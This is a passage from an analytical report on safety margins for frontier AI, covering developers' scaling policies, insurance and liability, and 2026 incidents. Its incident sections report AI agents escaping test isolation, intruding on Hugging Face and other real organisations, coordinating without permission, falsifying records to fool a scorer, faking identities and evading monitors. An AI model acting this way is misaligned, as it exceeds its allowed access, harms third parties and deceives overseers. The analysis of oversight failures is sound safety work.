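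The accidents led to new equipment and procedures, but when Benjamin and colleagues surveyed nuclear policy after Fukushima, there was still no rule requiring calculated risk to be below the acceptable level by a set margin, such as a factor of five.

Downer would rely less on the probability. He argues that if regulators cannot know how often reactors melt down, they should study what a meltdown would do and prepare for it. In 1957 American officials examined the consequences of a possible major accident, but he says the 1975 study ended that practice by making such accidents seem too unlikely to consider. Evacuation plans came to focus on small leaks, and at the time of Fukushima the NRC's fallout models reached only 50 miles from a plant.

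## Margins now set for AI by developers and insurers

The safety margins in use for AI at the end of 2026 come mostly from policies that the companies building the most powerful models wrote for themselves. Nuclear engineers can compare their calculations with three accidents, but these companies have no AI catastrophe to compare theirs with. In its policy, a company names a dangerous capability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and promises certain protections once a model has it. The margin is the distance the company keeps between that capability threshold and the models it has tested, so that no model crosses the threshold unnoticed between tests.

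### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to put a number on this distance. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, a model that passed its tests was supposed to be at least a factor of six in effective compute below the scale at which it might become dangerous. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in training efficiency. Anthropic also had to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Because four is less than six, a model that had just passed should not have been able to reach the threshold before its next test.

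In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the buffer and extended the interval to six months. It acknowledged that its latest tests had finished three days late, and said a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. It also acknowledged that its tests in one field were not designed to establish a sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes a precise buffer as an "aspirational goal".

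These complaints were reasonable. A sixfold buffer that nobody can measure somewhat resembles the safety factor of 3 on the Boston molasses tank, which existed only in the specification. But the buffer's replacement gave no number. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a model without stronger safeguards to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

The February 2026 rewrite dropped a bigger commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone, because if careful developers pause and careless ones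 don't, the careless ones set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. One is when it has, or is about to have, a model that can greatly accelerate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The other is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are worse. Neither promise covers the case that seems most likely, a close race in which some rivals are careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

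Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Hardly any of the revisions were responses to failure. The reasons given are late tests, ambiguous wording, immature science and competition. No loss has exceeded the margin, so nobody knows whether a margin of six was too large or too small. The chief executive proposes any new margin, and the board approves it after consulting a trust that has a role in the company's governance. All of them answer for the company that the margin slows down.

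### How far a model can move between tests

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has neither the sixfold buffer nor the fourfold trigger. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report, its overall assessment of the danger from its models, every three to six months. Whether that is often enough depends on how fast the models improve.

The policy contains a convenient example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, so that effective compute grows ninefold, doubling about every 3.8 months. If progress speeds up by a factor m, growth over t months is

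9^(m × t/12).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The table uses the policy's example as the old rate and is based on the assumption that benchmark scores and the logarithm of effective compute speed up together.

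| Speed of progress | Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Time to use up a sixfold buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 3.8 months | 1.7× | 3× | 9.8 months |
| 1.5 times the old rate | 2.5 months | 2.3× | 5.2× | 6.5 months |
| 1.9 times | 2.0 months | 2.8× | 8.1× | 5.2 months |
| 2.8 times | 1.4 months | 4.7× | 22× | 3.5 months |

At the old rate, a sixfold buffer would last well beyond the six months between tests. At METR's central estimate, it would run out after about five months. In every row, both the three-month interval that Anthropic gave up in 2024 and the fourfold trigger would have required a new test before the buffer ran out. At 1.9 times the old rate, the fourfold trigger would have required one after four months.

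These figures are rough because the ninefold growth is an illustration, not a measurement, and a benchmark score may not track the abilities that matter for a catastrophe. The table also assumes that models improve smoothly. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own risk assessment that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and a sixfold buffer might give very little protection against a sudden jump.

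In addition to its scheduled reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research. At 1.9 times the old rate, effective compute grows about 40 percent in 30 days, which is tolerable. But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, not when the model is ready. METR reported that three internal models finished training between July and October 2026, so several can be finished within one reporting interval.

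### A threshold met by expectation

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns this acceleration. Anthropic considers it met if AI systems could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would otherwise have, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Progress has to be twice as fast as in any extended period before AI helped much.

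Anthropic's August 2026 report put the acceleration below the threshold factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, read METR's wider assessment and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold (Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) sets out the two conditions).

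The estimate of 1.97 was just below the threshold of 2, but its confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the measurement could not show whether the threshold had been crossed. A threshold with a buffer would have required action at, say, 1.5, which even the low end of the interval had reached. Anthropic's policy does mention that earlier thresholds, which would be easier to measure and carry lighter requirements, might be sensible.

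On 10 November Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for its newest released model, dated the day before, said that model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be true, because the system card assessed a single model rather than a trend. Eight days earlier the company had also disclosed that in the past it had identified a significant acceleration only after it happened, explaining that much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators.

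That admission is the closest any of these allowances has come to being tested against an outcome. A warning came late because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Nobody was hurt. Acting on a forecast is the right correction for a late signal, and the policy allowed for it, but outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details would help others go faster, and promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

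Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour, and systematically test its models' motives. Separately, it postponed training its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*), although the delay followed a summer of incidents involving AI agents. If he is right, this is a rare case of a safety margin being widened without a loss to prompt it.

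### What Anthropic allows for misalignment it has not found

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer than any other developer document considered here to an explicit allowance for unknown hazards. It treats the expected harm from known misalignment separately from the chance that a model has severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic argues that such unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", based on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to go wrong, a review of how it trained the models being assessed, and tests of their behaviour.

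The deliberate experiments share the weakness of testing to destruction, because researchers mostly create the kinds of misalignment they have already imagined.

The record of earlier models is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose Anthropic had trained 30 similar models and knew for certain that all were sound. By the 3/n rule, the misalignment rate could still be as high as about 10 percent per model, which is too high to call "very unlikely". Nobody can be certain that all 30 were sound, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, a limitation Anthropic also lists. A prior belief that misalignment is rare would lower the estimate, but the allowance would then rest mostly on that belief.

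### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of danger, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release. The High level therefore works as a kind of buffer for the Critical one, but the gap between them is defined only in words. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the direction of the safeguards against misuse but finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

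Until April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI replaced this ceiling with the rule about sufficient safeguards, and that it would even consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. A competitor's carelessness can therefore loosen OpenAI's margin, much as NASA used a waiver on one flight to argue for a waiver on the next. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

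OpenAI has, however, acted while still uncertain whether a model was dangerous. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Anthropic had similarly given Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. In February 2026 it took a more limited precaution with Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that the model had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway because ruling the threshold out was becoming harder.

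When tests are poor, it is sensible to set a margin by assuming that a danger is present if it cannot be ruled out. This method doesn't depend on a past accident, and the margin widens as uncertainty grows. But the rule places a greater burden on the company as its tests get worse, which gives the company a reason to decide that it can rule the danger out. NASA reversed the burden of proof in this way before the Challenger launch, when engineers who doubted the seals had to show that the launch was unsafe.

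Google includes a safety buffer in its testing but has not published its size. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test models often enough to have notice before they reached a dangerous level. The first version of its framework set the interval at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google instead assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if their capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for safety. It also sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level, meant to trigger before a model can reach that level untested. Google may test more often or move these thresholds if progress suggests that the "safety buffer" is too small.

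That is the only one of the three current policies that ties the size of a buffer to the measured speed of progress, the quantity that mattered in the table. It is also easy to misuse. When a model sets off an alert and Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, Google may update the alert threshold as part of its response. This is calibration if the alarm was false, but if the judgement is wrong, Google is doing what NASA did with the turbine blades when it stopped counting a crack as a failure. Outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened, and the critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

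At all three companies, later models differ from earlier ones more than a new Boeing differs from an old one. Even if a threshold was adequate for one generation, that is weak evidence that it will be adequate for the next.

### What insurers exclude and what they sell

An insurer can raise its loading, lower the maximum it will pay, or refuse the risk. Many have started by refusing AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

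Insurers said they were concerned less about the size of any one claim than about how many could arrive together. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one AI provider's mistake.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 claim. The expected loss is $10 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about $1 million, and the loading formula from hurricane insurance, with k = 0.2, gives a loading of $200,000. If every customer relies on the same AI model and a single fault would trigger all the claims, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer now has a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion. The standard deviation is about $100 million and the loading is $20 million,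 a hundred times higher.

Some insurers do sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a product from the start-up Armilla that pays when an AI system performs markedly worse than it did in an initial assessment. OpenAI arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times, although another person put the amount much lower. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, which is five times $300 million.

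Insurers can price performance cover without a claims history because they can test the product. If a customer-service chatbot makes 20 costly errors in 10,000 test conversations, the error rate is 0.2 percent. Over 100,000 real conversations, the insurer should expect about 200 errors, which at $500 each would cost $100,000 before any loading. The losses are frequent, small and usually traceable, and the insurer can change its price every year. The test results may no longer apply if the supplier replaces the underlying model, which could happen within a week of the test. Even so, insurers in this market could use losses to correct their margins quite quickly.

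None of these margins helps with catastrophe, because tests can't produce the rare event and insurers need not estimate losses above their policy limits. Exclusions make matters worse in one respect, since an insurer receives no claims for a risk it excludes and so learns nothing from its customers' losses.

### Making developers pay for losses nobody can insure

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends compulsory insurance, which would stop insurers and developers from avoiding the question. But the coverage limit would cap the insurer's losses. If the law required $1 billion of cover and a catastrophe cost $1 trillion, the insurer would bear a thousandth of the loss and have little reason to spend more on preventing it than that share justified. It would still have reason to prevent ordinary accidents, and some of those safeguards would presumably help with worse ones. Premiums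 could also fall for reasons unrelated to the danger, as catastrophe reinsurance prices did in 2026 when capital was plentiful.

The law professor Gabriel Weil makes a more ambitious proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No court could collect damages for the worst outcomes, because the developer would be bankrupt or the court would no longer exist, so developers have too little reason to prevent them. Weil would have courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where the harm came from the kind of failure that could have been catastrophic. He would also make developers strictly liable, so that victims need not prove carelessness, and require them to carry insurance.

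Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion. If the same weakness is likely to cause four smaller accidents that reach court, punitive damages of $250 million in each would make the developer liable for the full $1 billion.

There are serious legal objections. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also held in 2003, in *State Farm v. Campbell*, that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. If each accident did $5 million of ordinary damage, this limit would normally cap the punitive award at about $45 million, less than a fifth of what the calculation requires. A legislature could allow punitive damages for conduct that was not malicious or reckless, but it could not remove the constitutional limit.

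The other objection, which would remain even if judges could award any amount, is that someone has to estimate the 1 in 100,000 figure. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000, each award should be $2.5 billion, and the accident before the court will rarely show which is right. Experts for the developer and the victim could reasonably differ by a factor of a thousand. Weil's scheme would still help, because even a badly estimated penalty gives a developer more reason to be careful than no penalty does. But it depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe.

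## The 2026 AI agent incidents as possible near-misses

In 2026, during tests by companies and a government institute, some AI agents (models that can run programs and use other tools to complete a task) attacked the computers of real organisations. No one has reported an injury, and the agents were mostly trying to pass the tests. But if these incidents are near-misses for a catastrophe, analysts might be able to use them to estimate the risk of an accident that has not happened, as the US nuclear regulator does with precursors.

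### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, during a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report.

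| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and decide not to stop the test |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the server; OpenAI rebuilds it and closes the routes it has found |
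| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads the company to connect its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

OpenAI therefore had at least three warnings before the break-in. It says the leaders who handled the July crash did not understand that the agents had been communicating.

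Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had found those answers, which OpenAI's version did not do.

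The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. On 19 July agents also gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The company says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The outside investigation had limits. It mostly covered one week, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read much of the material.

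### Unauthorised access elsewhere

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left access open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. The two organisations Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

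The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found problems in its own tests on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. The person refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases an attempt nearly succeeded and only human vigilance prevented it.

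Other cases followed. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records were found among the files. OpenAI also found that agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites, although they apparently exposed no private information. In one case they copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Meta and Google have also disclosed unauthorised access. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

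### How quickly the tests stopped

The people in charge acted within hours or days of recognising the problem, but recognising it took much longer. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day its review first found signs of internet access. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym the day after its alert.

| Organisation | Unauthorised activity began | Tests stopped | Gap |
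|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26 May | 20 July | 55 days |
| Anthropic | April | 23 July | About three months |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Three days |

The OpenAI row ignores the brief interruption in early July, after which the tests resumed.

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the attack. It then paused part of the training of models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. It also began using automatic monitors to read the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If a monitor raises a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic also temporarily halted some training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting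 Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically written entry in a public incident database.

In September another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has called for safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. These would put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, whereas before Challenger's launch it fell on those who had doubts.

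The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the second pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found.

### Near-misses for what?

These incidents were losses as well as near-misses, because organisations lost data and credentials and had to clean up their systems. Such losses suit failure feedback well because they are fairly frequent, everyone survives them, and investigators can usually trace the cause. Developers could plausibly use them to learn how much protection it takes to keep an agent inside a test.

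Whether the incidents are also near-misses for an irreversible loss of control depends on whether such a catastrophe would begin in the same way. Anthropic's three cases look least like the start of one. The company regards them as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment and saw no evidence that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. Closing the internet connection would have prevented them. But one model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, and another correctly concluded that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way out of that conclusion, so the cause was not entirely operational.

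The Hugging Face intrusion resembles the feared accident more closely. Agents got around their isolation, cooperated without permission for days, and falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records investigators examined. They did this to fool a scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to hide from people. But the same methods could mislead a person reading the records. AISI's agent deceived people, or tried to, though nobody had told it to.

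These cases matter even though the agents were only pursuing a good score. An ordinary fault also left a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators' response showed what could go wrong at Three Mile Island. But nobody knows whether agents pursuing a score would ever go on to resist being shut down. The Decoder reports that METR wants incident investigations to establish whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Until that is known, the most anyone can say is that some of the early steps have now occurred.

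### Three numbers

To turn near-misses into an estimate of risk, analysts need the number of events, the number of comparable runs, and the chance that each event would have become a catastrophe. If p₁, p₂ and so on are those chances, and N is the number of runs, then

risk per run ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + …) / N.

The table shows what is public.

| Source | Events | Comparable runs | Chance of catastrophe per event |
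|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face intrusion | One intrusion involving about 700 agents | "Tens of thousands" of agents | Not published |
| Anthropic, July review | Three incidents in six runs | 141,006 | Not published |
| AISI, July tests | 19 actions in ten runs | 122 | Not published |

Even the first column depends on how the events are counted. The 700 agents shared information and encouraged one another, so counting them as 700 independent events would repeat the mistake of treating Fukushima's three melted reactors as three separate accidents. But counting them as one event in tens of thousands of runs makes the behaviour look rarer than it was.

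AISI's incident rate has an unusually clear denominator, because AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. It found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten runs, or 8.2 percent. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 4 to 15 percent. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs were not fully independent: one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

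The average also combines very different rates for different models. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21 percent), and the other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3 percent).

These rates apply only to conditions like AISI's. AISI gave the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Conditions are different for ordinary customers, and also for agents doing research inside AI companies, whose behaviour may matter more for catastrophe. OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software could cut its tendency to attack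 outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about 1 in 23,500, a rate nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's. Most of that gap may come from what each organisation counted. Anthropic counted successful break-ins among all runs that could have reached the internet, while AISI counted attempts in a single difficult challenge. If none of AISI's 122 runs involved a successful break-in, the 3/n rule makes that result compatible with any rate up to about 2.5 percent, including Anthropic's. A shared definition of an event would improve the comparison more than greater precision in either figure.

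The third number is the hardest to estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks three more things would have had to go wrong after the Hugging Face intrusion, and gives a 1 in 20 chance that nobody notices the agents for months, a 1 in 50 chance that they use the time to gain a foothold that staff cannot remove, and a 1 in 100 chance that this leads to an irreversible loss of control. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000. A colleague who thinks each step is ten times as likely gets 1 in 100.

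Both analysts' figures can be applied to Anthropic's six runs by assuming that each run was equally dangerous. If the company makes ten million similar runs the following year, the first analyst's figure implies about 0.004 catastrophes and the second's about four. Better counts of events and runs would not settle this disagreement, because a tenfold change in the third number changes the result tenfold.

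The NRC can narrow such disagreements because generators and pumps fail often enough to count. Some of the AI steps could also become measurable. Developers could rerun an incident many times in a sealed copy of the network, changing the instructions or removing the human who intervened, and record how far the agents get. That would be a form of testing to destruction, with the same weakness that the experimenters choose which sequences to try. There may be no safe experiment for the last step, from a hold that staff cannot remove to a permanent loss of control.

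### Whether the corrections went deep enough

The incidents arguably led to real revision. OpenAI delayed valuable training twice, and Anthropic searched its own records for problems when nobody had complained. Some of the new measures are also general. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning, combined with a rule for stopping the run, doesn't require anyone to predict which software the agent will exploit. In that respect it resembles the portable pumps that American reactor operators bought after Fukushima.

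OpenAI's response time also seems to have improved. If the September pause lasted 11 days, it began on 20 September, the date the Press Trust of India gives for the escape. Condon dates the decision to halt training to 25 September. Even by Condon's date, OpenAI took five days to respond, compared with 55 in the summer.

The early July repair supports a more pessimistic reading. OpenAI closed the routes out that it had discovered and restarted its tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day. Its September exercise found more ways out, which shows that the company had begun to look beyond the last fault, but also that the summer's repairs had left many others. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. But a separate pilot review by METR and Redwood earlier in 2026 had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions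 from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this by late October.

OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is a generous test, because the company had already improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident. A fairer test would use incidents that the people tuning the monitors had never seen.

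Not everyone learned this lesson. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October, after all these disclosures, in which agents being tested by another organisation probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff. The agents did not access any private data.

Some evidence suggests that surviving earlier tests had made people too comfortable. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June after seeing what the agents were doing. This resembles NASA's decision to keep flying the Shuttle despite O-ring damage, although a few weeks of bad judgement are much weaker evidence of normalised deviance than years of such flights. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. Repeated pauses could keep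 the company alert, or they could lead it to treat escapes as routine interruptions that end after a week or two.

### What reporting rules would collect

Most of what outsiders know comes from voluntary disclosures, which vary in quality. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, has listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median delay from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12 percent named the exact model, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026).

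California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. One category covers near-misses in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The falsified records in the Hugging Face case might qualify, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Anthropic's three cases probably would not qualify.

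New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian law closely but sets a deadline of 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed and Meta has not, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. That category fits the Hugging Face intrusion better than the Californian ones do, but it is less clear whether the Act covers a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

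These deadlines generally start once a developer knows about an incident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion two days after the alert that led it to investigate, sooner than any of the three general deadlines would have required. A legal deadline would have helped only if it had applied to the signs in May and June, before the intrusion.

Aviation has a system for warnings of that kind. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their approach instructions, and 92 people died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash, but United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 NASA began the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and controllers can report errors confidentially. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that are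 reported promptly. In a 2023 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Kris Shrishak suggested applying aviation's approach to near-misses to AI.

Such a reporting system might have carried the May warning from OpenAI's internal team to other developers, including Anthropic, whose agents were already on the internet. It works best when many people see the same kind of hazard and would otherwise fear punishment for admitting it. AI has only a few leading developers, so removing names from a report would do less to hide its source. A company's lawyers might also worry about what the report reveals to competitors.

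It would also supply only part of the missing data. Voluntary reports show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs, because nobody knows what share of events people report. Aviation has separate records of how many flights take place. None of the three AI laws requires an incident report to state how many comparable runs ended without trouble, though California also asks large developers for regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which could include such a count. The count need not take long. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and published its figure of 141,006 runs a week later.

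## AI catastrophes that would leave no second attempt

OpenAI could revise its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face because both companies and the investigators could still function. No one could make such corrections after an AI catastrophe that killed everyone or left people permanently unable to overrule AI systems.

### The argument from irreversible loss

The general form of this argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A car theft affects one person, who recovers. A genocide can destroy a whole people while the rest of the world survives. An existential risk affects everyone and allows no recovery, because it would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

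Bostrom argues that people learned to live with epidemics, wars and industrial accidents by trial and error, since humanity as a whole survived them. He calls that approach "unworkable" for existential risks, which people must foresee and pay to prevent beforehand. When Hurricane Andrew ruined eleven insurers, the surviving companies could learn from it, but humanity has no competitors that could learn from its ruin.

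Scientists faced a decision of this kind before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, when some worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not test this safely, so they had to rely on calculation. Physicists now know that ignition was impossible. Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people can only act on what they know when they decide.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the argument to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that researchers can experiment on weaker systems, but argue that an AI able to overpower humanity would be in a situation no weaker system had been in, so a method that passed every earlier test could fail on the first such AI. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. The comparison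 understates the stakes for AI developers, since NASA was able to launch other probes after it lost the Mars Climate Orbiter.

It is hard to dispute that people cannot use a loss to correct a safety margin if that loss leaves no second attempt. The disagreement is about how much they can learn beforehand.

### What smaller failures can teach beforehand

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in a 2022 post, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that people would have to get the first critical case right, but argued that they could learn from earlier experiments and failures. He also expects progress to be fairly continuous, with very useful systems arriving before overwhelmingly powerful ones. In a 2018 essay on the speed of AI takeoff, he predicted that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single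 year.

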